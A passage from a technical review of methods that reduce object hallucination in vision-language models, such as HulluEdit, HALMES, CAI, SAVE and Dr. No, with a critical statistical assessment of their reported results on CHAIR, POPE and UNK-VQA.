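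| DMAS on 500 COCO photographs | CHAIRₛ | CHAIRᵢ |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 51.0% → 30.8% | 15.2% → 11.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 45.0% → 38.0% | 11.8% → 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 47.4% → 43.2% | 10.0% → 9.5% |
| InternVL3 | 28.4% → 26.4% | 7.6% → 6.9% |

The improvement is large in the smaller LLaVA, but Qwen2.5-VL produces only 21 fewer captions with a hallucination and InternVL3 only 10 fewer. Two independent samples of 500 captions could easily differ by that much. Without recall or caption length, readers also cannot tell whether the captions describe less of the image.

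The choice of baseline inflates the headline result on MME. Yin and colleagues report that DMAS raises LLaVA's score by 94.66 points, from 565.33 to 659.99. But DMAS used greedy decoding, and in a later table comparing decoding methods, the unmodified model scores 604.99 with greedy decoding, which reduces the gain to 55 points.

On POPE's COCO questions, DMAS mainly makes LLaVA say "Yes" more often, which raises accuracy but also increases hallucination. LLaVA detects 86.6% of the present objects, up from 72.8%, but the reported accuracies imply that it also says "Yes" to about 13% of the absent ones, up from 10%.

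Yin and colleagues used AMBER both to build the vectors and to test them, which would normally make the result suspect. But vectors they built from a different dataset gave nearly the same F1 score on AMBER (86.9% against 87.2%). LLaVA's accuracy also rose on ScienceQA, from 52.8% to 62.3%, and on a set of questions that require outside knowledge, from 43.4% to 56.0%. Such large gains on knowledge questions suggest that the vectors change something general about how the model answers, not only how it uses the image.

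### HulluEdit: separate subspaces

A single direction can mix information from the image with the model's language prior. HulluEdit, by Lin and colleagues, is designed to separate the two by computing new directions for every generated token. At layer 26, it weights the image tokens by their similarity to the current activation and finds the eight directions that capture most of the weighted set, which form the visual subspace. It then takes recent activations from text positions, removes whatever lies in the visual subspace, and uses the five main directions of what remains to represent the language prior. The rest of the current activation is the residual.

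Before the output layer, HulluEdit keeps the visual part *h*ᵥ and shrinks the prior part *h*ₚ and the residual *h*ᵣ:

*h*′ = *h*ᵥ + *h*ₚ / (1 + *a* + *b*) + *h*ᵣ / (1 + *a*)

The number *a* grows when the visual part is a small share of the activation, and *b* grows when the prior part is a large share. When *a* = *b* = 0.5, the prior part is halved and the residual shrinks to two thirds of its size. A gate allows the edit only when the visual share is low or the prior share is high.

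The subspaces are at right angles, so shrinking the prior part does not change the visual part. This guarantees that the eight directions in the visual part survive, although Lin and colleagues present it as a mathematical guarantee that visual evidence survives. Visual information outside those directions is in the residual, which does shrink. Lin and colleagues suggest this is why LLaVA's counting score on MME fell from 118 to 105 while its existence, position and colour scores rose. The eight directions may also contain more than visual evidence. Saini and colleagues found that the strongest directions in image tokens partly reflect the statistics of captions, so a method that picks the strongest directions could protect those statistics too.

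For captions of up to 64 tokens, CHAIRₛ fell from 20.4% to 13.0% in LLaVA-1.5 and from 22.9% to 13.6% in mPLUG-Owl2, better than Nullu in both. It fell from 32.4% to 23.6% in MiniGPT-4, where Nullu did better. Without the gate, the edit applied to every token and LLaVA-1.5's CHAIRₛ was 22.9%, worse than with no edit.

Lin and colleagues report almost no change in BLEU, which measures word overlap with reference captions. They do not report recall, so the edited captions may mention fewer real objects. In their example, the edit removes an invented backpack, but the new caption mentions a motorcycle four times instead of three and repeatedly mentions a sign. Repeating a real object can itself lower CHAIRᵢ. As with MESA, the models are old, and the most recent results available for HulluEdit are on models from 2023.

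### HALMES: deciding when to intervene

HulluEdit's gate is a fixed rule, whereas *HALMES* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trains one. The method monitors attention while the model generates text and switches on contrastive decoding when a hallucination seems likely. It does not change activations itself.

The gate is a two-layer network. Its inputs are each head's attention to the image, the average attention to the prompt and to earlier words, the ratio of attention to text and image, and how widely the attention is spread. Hu and colleagues trained it on captions of 5,000 COCO photographs, using the span of words before each object and CHAIR's label for that object. The gate reached an AUROC of 91.3% on Qwen3-VL-8B and 90.5% on InternVL3.5-8B.

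Position in the caption could account for much of that, as it did for some other attention-based detectors. Hu and colleagues discard every real object mentioned after the first hallucinated one, so all the hallucinated examples in a training caption come after all the real ones, which makes position more predictive. The right baseline would be a gate whose only input is the number of words the model has written so far.

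They did run a good control on the timing. HALMES switched the contrast on at about 70% of steps, so they compared it with switching it on at a random 70%, and with a repeating cycle of seven steps on and three off. The results are averages over five contrastive methods on 100 photographs:

| | CHAIRₛ | CHAIRᵢ | Share of annotated objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contrast | 37.0% | 14.5% | 38.8% |
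| Contrast at every step | 36.4% | 13.1% | 40.7% |
| Random 70% of steps | 36.9% | 14.6% | 40.8% |
| Seven steps on, three off | 36.5% | 14.7% | 41.0% |
| HALMES | 32.4% | 12.3% | 44.8% |

HALMES does better than applying contrast equally often at other times, and its captions mention more real objects. The sample is small, but most steering studies lack this kind of comparison.

In the larger tests, HALMES is clearly better than constant contrast but not always better than the unmodified model. On COCO, InternVL3.5-8B had a CHAIRₛ of 43.2% with ordinary sampling and 35.6 to 38.4% with the five HALMES versions, which mentioned at least as many real objects. On AMBER, the unmodified Qwen3-VL-8B hallucinated in 35.3% of captions with beam search and 35.6% with sampling, and all five HALMES versions did worse, at 37.3% to 40.0%. Hu and colleagues do not include greedy decoding, which beat every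 contrastive method in the captioning tests by Bendre and colleagues.

### Changing attention to the image

If a model hallucinates because it attends too little to the image, increasing that attention should help. An earlier method, PAI, raises attention to all image tokens alike. *See Only When Needed* (Lei, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) presents context-aware attention intervention (CAI), which is meant to raise attention only to relevant patches, and only when the model is uncertain about a word.

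CAI compares the current token with each image token at layer 0, where the activations are still close to single words and patches. It turns the cosine similarity into a weight *w* between 0 and 1 with the logistic function, and changes each attention score *s* before the softmax:

*s*′ = *s* + |*s*| *w*

CAI intervenes only in the last few layers, from about layer 27 of 32 in LLaVA, and only if the logit lens at the previous layer gives a spread-out prediction for the next word.

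The method only weakly favors some patches over others. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so the logistic function returns a weight between 0.27 and 0.73, and a patch with no similarity to the word still gets 0.5. The choice of layers and words may therefore matter more than the choice of patches. Lei and colleagues could test this by setting every weight to 0.5.

They separate the effect of attention from that of contrastive decoding, which they offer as an optional extra:

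| LLaVA-1.5 | CHAIRₛ | POPE, A-OKVQA photographs | MME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 56.6% | 74.8% | 588 |
| PAI, attention only | 54.8% | 74.6% | 582 |
| CAI, attention only | 43.6% | 77.1% | 608 |
| CAI with contrastive decoding | 39.6% | 83.7% | 660 |

Attention accounts for 13 of the 17 points for captions, but only 2.3 of the 8.9 for POPE and 20 of the 72 for MME, although Lei and colleagues describe the contrast as a supplement. They chose the layer and the threshold using one of the POPE sets they report results on. InstructBLIP's captions barely improved, with CHAIRₛ falling from 54.2% to 52.8% at a limit of 128 tokens. The paper gives no figures for recall or length for either model.

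CAI also misses hallucinations when the model is confident in them. In one of the paper's examples, LLaVA mentions a plane that isn't there, but its prediction is never uncertain enough to trigger CAI. As the comparison of detectors showed, errors caused by the language prior are often confident, so CAI may skip many of the cases it was meant to correct.

A more basic objection is that the amount of attention a patch receives does not show what information the model took from it. *Same Attention, Different Truths* applied the logit lens to the image patches that LLaVA-1.5-7B attends to most in layers 20 to 27. When the model correctly named a suitcase, those patches decoded to word pieces such as "suit" and "lug". When it hallucinated a cell phone, it attended just as strongly to a blurry patch on the ground, but that patch did not decode to "cell phone".

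The study then covered the most attended patches and had the model describe the photograph again. About two thirds of the hallucinations disappeared, which suggests that the model had misread something unclear in those patches. More attention to the same patches could make such hallucinations worse. In the remaining third, the model mentioned the hallucinated object again and its attention moved elsewhere, as expected if the text had produced the word. Some hallucinations may again have disappeared only because the model wrote a new caption, and covering the same number of random patches would show how many.

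### Comparing the methods on POPE

These methods produce very similar results on yes-or-no questions. The table gives LLaVA-1.5's accuracy with each method, averaged over POPE's random, popular and adversarial splits. The images are COCO photographs, except perhaps for HulluEdit, where Lin and colleagues do not name the image collection. CAI's figure includes contrastive decoding.

| Method | Unmodified model | With the method |
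|---|---|---|
| VTI | 79.8% | 86.5% |
| MESA | 81.4% | 87.0% |
| DMAS | 81.4% | 86.8% |
| HulluEdit | 82.6% | 86.8% |
| CAI | 80.8% | 86.0% |
| Constant added to the gap between "Yes" and "No" | 85.5% | 86.9% |

The last row shows the constant shift that Bendre and colleagues tested. Five quite different interventions come within a point of its accuracy. Their reported gains of 4 to 7 points are large mainly because the unmodified model scores so low. The studies use different prompts and ways of reading the answer, so the rows are not strictly comparable. Similar accuracy does not prove that the methods work by shifting answers, but POPE accuracy provides no evidence that any of them does more than that.

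VTI is the strongest candidate for an exception. In Yin and colleagues' comparison, it raised the share of present objects that LLaVA detects from 72.8% to 82.1%, and the accuracies imply that wrong "Yes" answers fell slightly, from about 10% to 9%. A constant shift cannot improve both rates, but switching from sampling to greedy decoding can. The baseline probably used sampling, since its MME score is well below the score with greedy decoding.

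### Access and preparation

The methods differ a lot in what they need before and during use.

| Method | Preparation | What changes at run time | Extra work |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProjectAway | Settings tuned on 500 labelled photographs | Image tokens at one layer | A first caption, to find doubtful objects |
| VTI | 50 photographs with correct and altered captions | All layers of the encoder and language model | Adding vectors |
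| Nullu | Pairs of truthful and hallucinated captions | Nothing, since the weights are already edited | None |
| MESA | A small network trained on degraded photographs | All layers of the language model | Adding vectors |
| DMAS | Labelled questions and an object detector | Selected attention heads | Matching the question to a cluster |
| HulluEdit | Strengths and thresholds | The last layer | Two matrix decompositions per token |
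| HALMES | A gate trained on labelled captions of 5,000 photographs | Output logits | Reading attention, and a second run when triggered |
| CAI | A starting layer and a threshold | Attention scores in late layers | 3% more time per token, or 47% with contrast |

Preparation can work with less data. DMAS did almost as well on most tests when Yin and colleagues used a quarter of the questions. Tuning often takes more work. DMAS has two strengths with 11 candidate values each and six candidate numbers of heads, which makes 726 combinations. A team that moves to another model has to search again. The search also requires separate test photographs, because the best of 726 settings will score well partly by luck.

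Nullu is the easiest to deploy because serving programs such as vLLM can load its edited weights like any others. HALMES and CAI are the hardest to adapt to the newest models because they need attention scores for the image tokens. Fast attention code does not store these scores, and three quarters of the layers in Qwen3.5-9B do not have them. CAI intervenes in the last five layers of LLaVA, but only two of the last five layers in Qwen3.5-9B would have scores to change. Methods that edit the residual stream, such as ProjectAway and MESA, don't have this problem, though their directions and strengths would need to be found again for a new model.

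## Finding and steering sparse features

A steering vector averaged over many captions can change caption length and wording as well as the rate of hallucination, as VTI's did. Sparse autoencoders split an activation into many separate features, so a researcher can try to change one without changing the rest.

### How a sparse autoencoder separates concepts

The residual stream of LLaVA-1.5-7B has 4,096 numbers, so at most 4,096 directions in it can be at right angles to one another. The model probably represents far more concepts than that. The leading explanation is superposition, in which concepts have directions that are only nearly at right angles. The concepts interfere with each other, but only slightly, because few occur at once. Superposition would explain why a single number in an activation often responds to several unrelated things.

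A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the concepts in an activation *x* again, using only a few features at a time. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, give the basic version:

encoder: *z* = ReLU(*W*ₑ *x* + *b*ₑ)

decoder: *x̂* = *W*ₔ *z* + *b*ₔ

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* Σ*ⱼ* |*zⱼ*|

ReLU turns negative numbers into zeros. The vector *z* has many more entries than *x*, often 8 to 64 times as many. Each entry is the strength of one feature, and each column of *W*ₔ is the direction that a feature adds to the reconstruction *x̂*. The loss combines the reconstruction error with a penalty on the total strength of the features. Many newer autoencoders drop the penalty and keep only the *k* strongest features.

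Suppose each activation has two numbers and the features are knife (1, 0), kettle (0, 1) and plate (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) equals both 3 × knife + 4 × kettle and 5 × plate. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the total strength is 7 for knife and kettle and only 5 for plate, so the penalty is lower for plate. If the photograph shows a knife and a kettle but no plate, the features describe it wrongly. A low loss therefore doesn't guarantee that the features match what the model represents.

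Some evidence suggests that the features are not arbitrary. Olson and colleagues trained autoencoders on every layer of the vision encoder DINOv2 and looked for features that were active for nearly all the ImageNet classes under a shared concept, such as whales. They found 479 among 491,520 features, only about one in a thousand, compared with 6 among the same number of random directions. However, any feature that responds to a single class automatically gets a perfect score on their measure.

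### Transcoders and circuit tracing

An autoencoder describes what an activation contains, but not how a layer produced it. A transcoder has the same encoder-decoder structure, but it learns to predict an MLP sublayer's output from that sublayer's input. Its reconstruction error is ‖MLP(*x*) − *ŷ*‖², where *x* is the sublayer's input and *ŷ* is the decoder's output. Each feature therefore connects a pattern in the sublayer's input to a direction in its output.

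Circuit tracing follows these connections through the network. If a feature in layer 5 has strength *z* and writes the direction *d*, and a feature in layer 9 reads the direction *e*, the first contributes about *z*(*d* · *e*) to the second at the same position. Attention heads carry contributions between positions. A researcher can use these contributions to trace a path from the image tokens that cover the knife to the word "knife".

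Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, trained a transcoder with 40,960 features for every layer of Gemma 3 4B, allowing 64 active features at a time. They used 500 million tokens, 200 million from text and 300 million from images with captions or questions. Training took about seven hours per layer on one graphics card. On average, the transcoders left 4.9% of the variation in the MLP outputs unexplained. This error is small for one layer but could add up along a path through many layers.

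They also trained autoencoders on the MLP outputs and compared them with the transcoders. For each word in a caption, they multiplied every feature's strength by its estimated effect on the word's logit, added up the results for each image patch, and removed the ten highest-scoring patches. In the examples they show, the transcoder's patches matched the named object better, and removing them lowered the word's probability more. But they give no average over photographs, so the claim that transcoders do better is supported only by selected examples.

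Another test paired photographs with questions that need no image, such as "What is 20 + 30?" Removing the patches that the transcoder ranked highest barely changed the answers. This is a weak test, because removing any patches should leave the answer to such a question unchanged. The traced circuits, which had few connections between the image and the answer, are more informative, but this result also comes from examples.

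### Predicting hallucination from 150 circuits

Damianos and colleagues then tested whether the shape of a circuit predicts hallucination. They traced Gemma's answers to 150 HaloQuest questions. GPT-5 had labelled 100 of these answers as hallucinated and 50 as correct. They described each circuit by five numbers, including its depth, the distance between the tokens it connects, and how evenly activity is spread over its features. A logistic regression on these numbers reached an AUC of 0.68, compared with 0.55 for random guessing.

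Random guessing should score 0.50, so its score of 0.55 shows how noisy such a small test is. With 100 hallucinated and 50 correct answers, an AUC of 0.68 has a standard error of about 0.04, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.59 to 0.77. The circuits therefore probably contain some information about which of these answers were wrong. The sample is too small to rank the method against other detectors or to show which of the five numbers matters.

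The information may also be trivial. The distance between connected tokens influenced the classifier most, and it averaged 64 in hallucinated answers and 70 in correct ones. Longer prompts and answers allow longer distances, so the classifier may partly measure length. It could also detect which type of HaloQuest question the model was answering. A classifier given only the question and the length of the answer would test both possibilities.

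The features are hard to interpret. Only 4 of the 40,960 in a layer were active for exactly one vocabulary token, while about half were active for between 21 and 100. A feature that responds to several tokens may still represent a single concept, as a cutlery feature would if it responded to "fork", "knife" and "spoon". But 45 features were active for every token tested, so they can't represent anything specific.

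### Labelling features with a blank image

A dictionary of thousands of features is of little use without labels. The usual method is to collect the images that activate a feature most strongly and prompt a model to describe what they have in common. A feature for branches may be mislabeled "bird" if it is most active in photographs of birds on branches.

In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) give the vision-language model a plain white image instead of photographs. They add one feature's direction at every position in the middle of the vision encoder and ask the model to describe the highlighted element. Its answer, such as "thin, intertwining branches", becomes the feature's label. They tested Gemma 3 27B and InternVL3-14B, using autoencoders that could hold up to 8,192 features. In Gemma's middle layer, 7,690 features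 were active at least once and received a label.

They scored the labels in four ways. The overlap score compares the patches where the feature was active with the areas of real photographs that a segmentation model marked as fitting the label. The CLIP score measures how similar the label is to the active patches according to CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The other two scores use images generated from the label. One is the feature's average activation on these images, and the other is the AUC for using that activation to tell them from random photographs.

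| Gemma 3, source of the label | Overlap | CLIP score | Activation on drawings | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering a blank image | 0.211 | 0.186 | 0.324 | 0.675 |
| Five most activating images | 0.211 | 0.190 | 0.330 | 0.723 |
| Steering while showing those images | 0.216 | 0.193 | 0.461 | 0.788 |

Steering alone is slightly worse than the usual method, and combining the two is best. The labels depend on the feature, since random directions of the same length gave an AUC of 0.44 and an activation of almost zero in a separate test on 1,000 features. The labels improved as the language model grew from 4 to 27 billion parameters.

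However, the largest Gemma described the white image as a stylised bird in flight even when no feature was added. A researcher who gets the label "bird" should therefore repeat the question without steering.

Ferrando and colleagues also looked at the 300 features where the overlap scores of the two basic methods differed most. When heatmaps marked the active patches, the usual method gave an animal label to 125 features that steering had labelled as background. Hiding the inactive patches reduced the number to 23. The usual method does make this mistake, but the counts don't show how common it is, because these 300 features were chosen for their large differences.

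### SAVE: one feature against object hallucination

In *SAVE*, Park, Yoo and colleagues (2025) use a single feature to reduce hallucination. They asked a model 10,000 questions about whether an object was in an image, half of them about absent objects. Each feature's score is the share of right answers in which it was active minus the share of wrong answers in which it was active, so a feature active in 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones scores 0.7. They then add the highest-scoring feature's direction to the activations of the prompt.

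| LLaVA-1.6-7B on 500 COCO photographs | CHAIRₛ | CHAIRᵢ |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 31.2% | 7.9% |
| Random features (average of five) | 31.0% | 7.7% |
| SAVE, best feature | 21.4% | 5.4% |
| Best three features | 30.2% | 7.2% |
| Best five features | 30.6% | 7.5% |
| VTI | 29.4% | 5.8% |
| VISTA, another steering method | 26.8% | 11.3% |

The drop from 156 to 107 captions with a hallucination is too large to be due to chance, and the results with random features show that the choice of feature matters. Park and colleagues attribute the poor results with three and five features to noise from the extra ones. But those features also scored highly, so the score is evidently a poor guide to which features reduce hallucination. The result also depends on strength. At the same layer, CHAIRₛ was 32.2% at strength 5, 29.4% at 10 and 21.4% at 15. The study does not mention using separate photographs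 to choose these settings.

Shorter captions may explain part of the improvement. In a speed test on LLaVA-NeXT-8B, SAVE generated 174 tokens, compared with 215 for the unmodified model, and Park and colleagues do not report recall. Lee's early-stopping control would show how much of the improvement remains at equal recall.

SAVE also lowered CHAIRₛ from 34.2% to 28.0% in LLaVA-NeXT-8B and from 40.0% to 20.2% in Qwen2-VL-7B. In these two models, it sets the feature to a fixed strength and replaces the whole activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction. Everything the autoencoder fails to reconstruct is lost, which could itself change the captions. Running the models on reconstructions with no feature changed would separate the effect of this loss from the effect of setting the feature.

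On POPE, LLaVA-1.6's accuracy rose by less than half a point on every split, while Qwen2-VL's fell from 86.7% to 85.2% on the adversarial split.

### Contrastive neuron steering

*Towards Interpretable Hallucination Analysis and Mitigation in LVLMs via Contrastive Neuron Steering* (Lyu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) edits the vision encoder's output before the language model receives it. The paper calls the autoencoder's features "neurons". In LLaVA-1.5, 10 of about 65,000 features were among the 20 strongest for every image. The other strong features varied with the image's content.

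Setting these image-specific features to zero lowered accuracy on POPE from 84.6% to 63.1%, while zeroing the always-on features or random ones changed almost nothing. This shows that the model answers questions about an image less accurately after losing most of the image's content. It doesn't establish Lyu and colleagues' conclusion that image-specific features are the main drivers of hallucination. Most of the random features were probably near zero already, because they came from outside the 20 strongest and the autoencoder keeps only about 20 active at a time.

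The method compares the features *z* of the original image with the features *z*′ of a noisy copy and exaggerates the difference:

*z*ⁿᵉʷ = *z* + *λ*(*z* − *z*′)

With *λ* = 1, a feature that falls from 3 to 1 under noise rises to 5. The always-on features do not change. The formula has the same form as contrastive decoding, but it changes the image features instead of the logits.

The autoencoder contributes less here than the method's name suggests. The decoder is linear, so decoding *z*ⁿᵉʷ gives *x̂* + *λ*(*x̂* − *x̂*′), where *x̂* and *x̂*′ are the reconstructions for the two images. Apart from reconstruction errors, a researcher could get the same result by applying this formula to the encoder's ordinary outputs. Only the special treatment of the always-on features requires a dictionary. In LLaVA-1.5, the full method lowered CHAIRₛ from 55.1% to 51.2%. Without that treatment, CHAIRₛ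 fell to 52.4%, so about 2.7 points of the 3.9-point reduction can be achieved without sparse features.

These results use sampling. Bendre and colleagues measured a CHAIRₛ of 50.0% for LLaVA-1.5-7B with plain greedy decoding, though perhaps with a different prompt or length limit. The AMBER results are more encouraging. The share of captions with a hallucination fell from 36.4% to 34.7% while the share of annotated objects mentioned rose from 51.0% to 52.4%, so the improvement, though small, doesn't come from describing less. The method adds only 14% to the running time.

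### Dr. No: declining unanswerable questions

A model should decline to answer "What is the fork made of?" if the photograph shows no fork. In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) looked for features that control whether a model declines or answers. They gave LLaVA-1.6-7B 5,000 answerable multiple-choice questions and 20,000 that they had made unanswerable, for example by swapping the image or removing the right option. Every question included "Unanswerable" as an option. Among the questions the model got right, they looked for features that were more active when it declined than when it answered, or the reverse.

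Dr. No strengthens the top three features for declining and weakens the top three for answering. A gate scales the edit for each question according to how active the declining features already are. The gate is 0.88 when those features are at their average level for declined questions and 0.12 when they are at their average level for answered questions.

In layer 24, one feature separated declined from answered questions with an AUC of 0.998. But Hasanov and colleagues had selected the examples by whether the model chose to decline or answer, so a feature that only encoded that choice would score just as well.

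The main test used UNK-VQA, a set of answerable and unanswerable questions about images. The harmonic mean of two accuracies *a* and *b* is 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*), which is low if either is low.

| LLaVA-1.6-7B on UNK-VQA | Answerable, answered correctly | Unanswerable, declined | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 37.5% | 33.2% | 35.2% |
| Instruction to decline when unsure | 6.1% | 93.8% | 11.5% |
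| Best uncertainty method | 30.4% | 48.5% | 37.3% |
| Dr. No | 31.5% | 50.3% | 38.7% |
| 16% of answers replaced at random (calculated) | 31.5% | 43.9% | 36.7% |

Hasanov and colleagues don't count how many answerable questions the model wrongly declined. Accuracy on these questions fell by 6 points, so the model lost at least 6 correct answers per 100 questions with Dr. No, presumably mostly through refusals. The number of wrong refusals would be higher if the model also declined questions it would have answered incorrectly.

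The last row shows what would happen if a random 16% of the unmodified model's answers were replaced with refusals. This loses as many correct answers as Dr. No does but catches 6.4 points fewer unanswerable questions, so Dr. No does distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Five of the six uncertainty methods are weak baselines, because their harmonic means, between 36.4% and 36.7%, were no better than that of random refusal.

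The reported results of a test of different wordings are inconsistent. When the option read "The image does not provide enough information", the unmodified model answered 32.9% of answerable questions correctly and declined 46.1% of unanswerable ones. With Dr. No, it answered 25.6% correctly and declined 63.0%. By the formula above, the harmonic mean is 38.4% without Dr. No and 36.4% with it, but the paper reports 34.8% and 38.4%, so either the accuracies or the means contain an error. If the accuracies are right, rewording the option worked about as well as steering, and adding steering to the new wording made the result worse.

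### Do simple directions work as well?

The main objection to all three methods is that a dictionary may be unnecessary. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering text-only models, found that even simple baselines, such as a steering vector made from a difference of averages, outperform sparse autoencoders. *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes training autoencoders as very resource-intensive.

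Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, reply that the benchmark underrated autoencoders. When they used labelled data to select and name the features, autoencoders performed nearly as well as LoRA, the fine-tuning method that serves as the benchmark's reference. The features may therefore be good enough if one picks the right ones. But part of the appeal of autoencoders is that they find features without labels, and this approach loses that advantage. A simple difference of averages also needs labelled examples, but it doesn't need a dictionary.

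For vision-language models, the best comparison comes from Hasanov and colleagues, who applied the same steering formula to ordinary activations, without an autoencoder. They also tried adding a constant to the logit of the refusal option. MM-UPD, their other benchmark, counts a pair of questions as correct only if the model answers the solvable one and declines the unsolvable one. The table gives the best setting from each of their sweeps:

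| LLaVA-1.6-7B | UNK-VQA, harmonic mean | MM-UPD, correct pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 35.2% | 38.4% |
| Random sparse features | 35.6% | 38.1% |
| Constant added to the refusal logit | 38.0% | 41.4% |
| Steering without an autoencoder | 38.2% | 40.3% |
| Dr. No | 38.7% | 44.4% |
| Declining when the answer's probability is low | 36.7% | 48.1% |

On UNK-VQA, Dr. No's autoencoder scores half a point higher than ordinary steering and 0.7 points higher than a constant. Neither difference is convincing, because Dr. No's 95% interval runs from 38.0% to 39.5%. On MM-UPD, Dr. No beats ordinary steering by 4 points, but its interval is wide (38.4% to 46.9%), and a threshold on output probability does better without access to activations. Dr. No is weakest when the right option is missing, where it gets 30.2% of pairs right and the threshold gets 41.3%. It does best when the question doesn't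 fit the image, with 57.6% compared to the threshold's 54.7%.

SAVE's lead over VTI and VISTA on LLaVA-1.6 looks like better evidence for sparse features, but the methods also use different examples to find their directions. On LLaVA-NeXT-8B, VTI had a lower CHAIRᵢ than SAVE (5.4% against 7.0%). A fairer test would be to steer with the difference between the average activations for right and wrong answers to SAVE's 10,000 questions.

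Choosing features separately for each question might make better use of a dictionary. *NeuronEye* (2026) criticises SAVE for selecting its features in advance and applying them whatever the user asks. It groups features into concepts, selects the groups that fit the question, and activates them only in certain image patches. For the question about the fork, this could mean strengthening cutlery features in the patches that show the knife and leaving the kettle's patches unchanged. An averaged steering vector can't do that, so an autoencoder is most likely to be worth the effort for this kind of steering.
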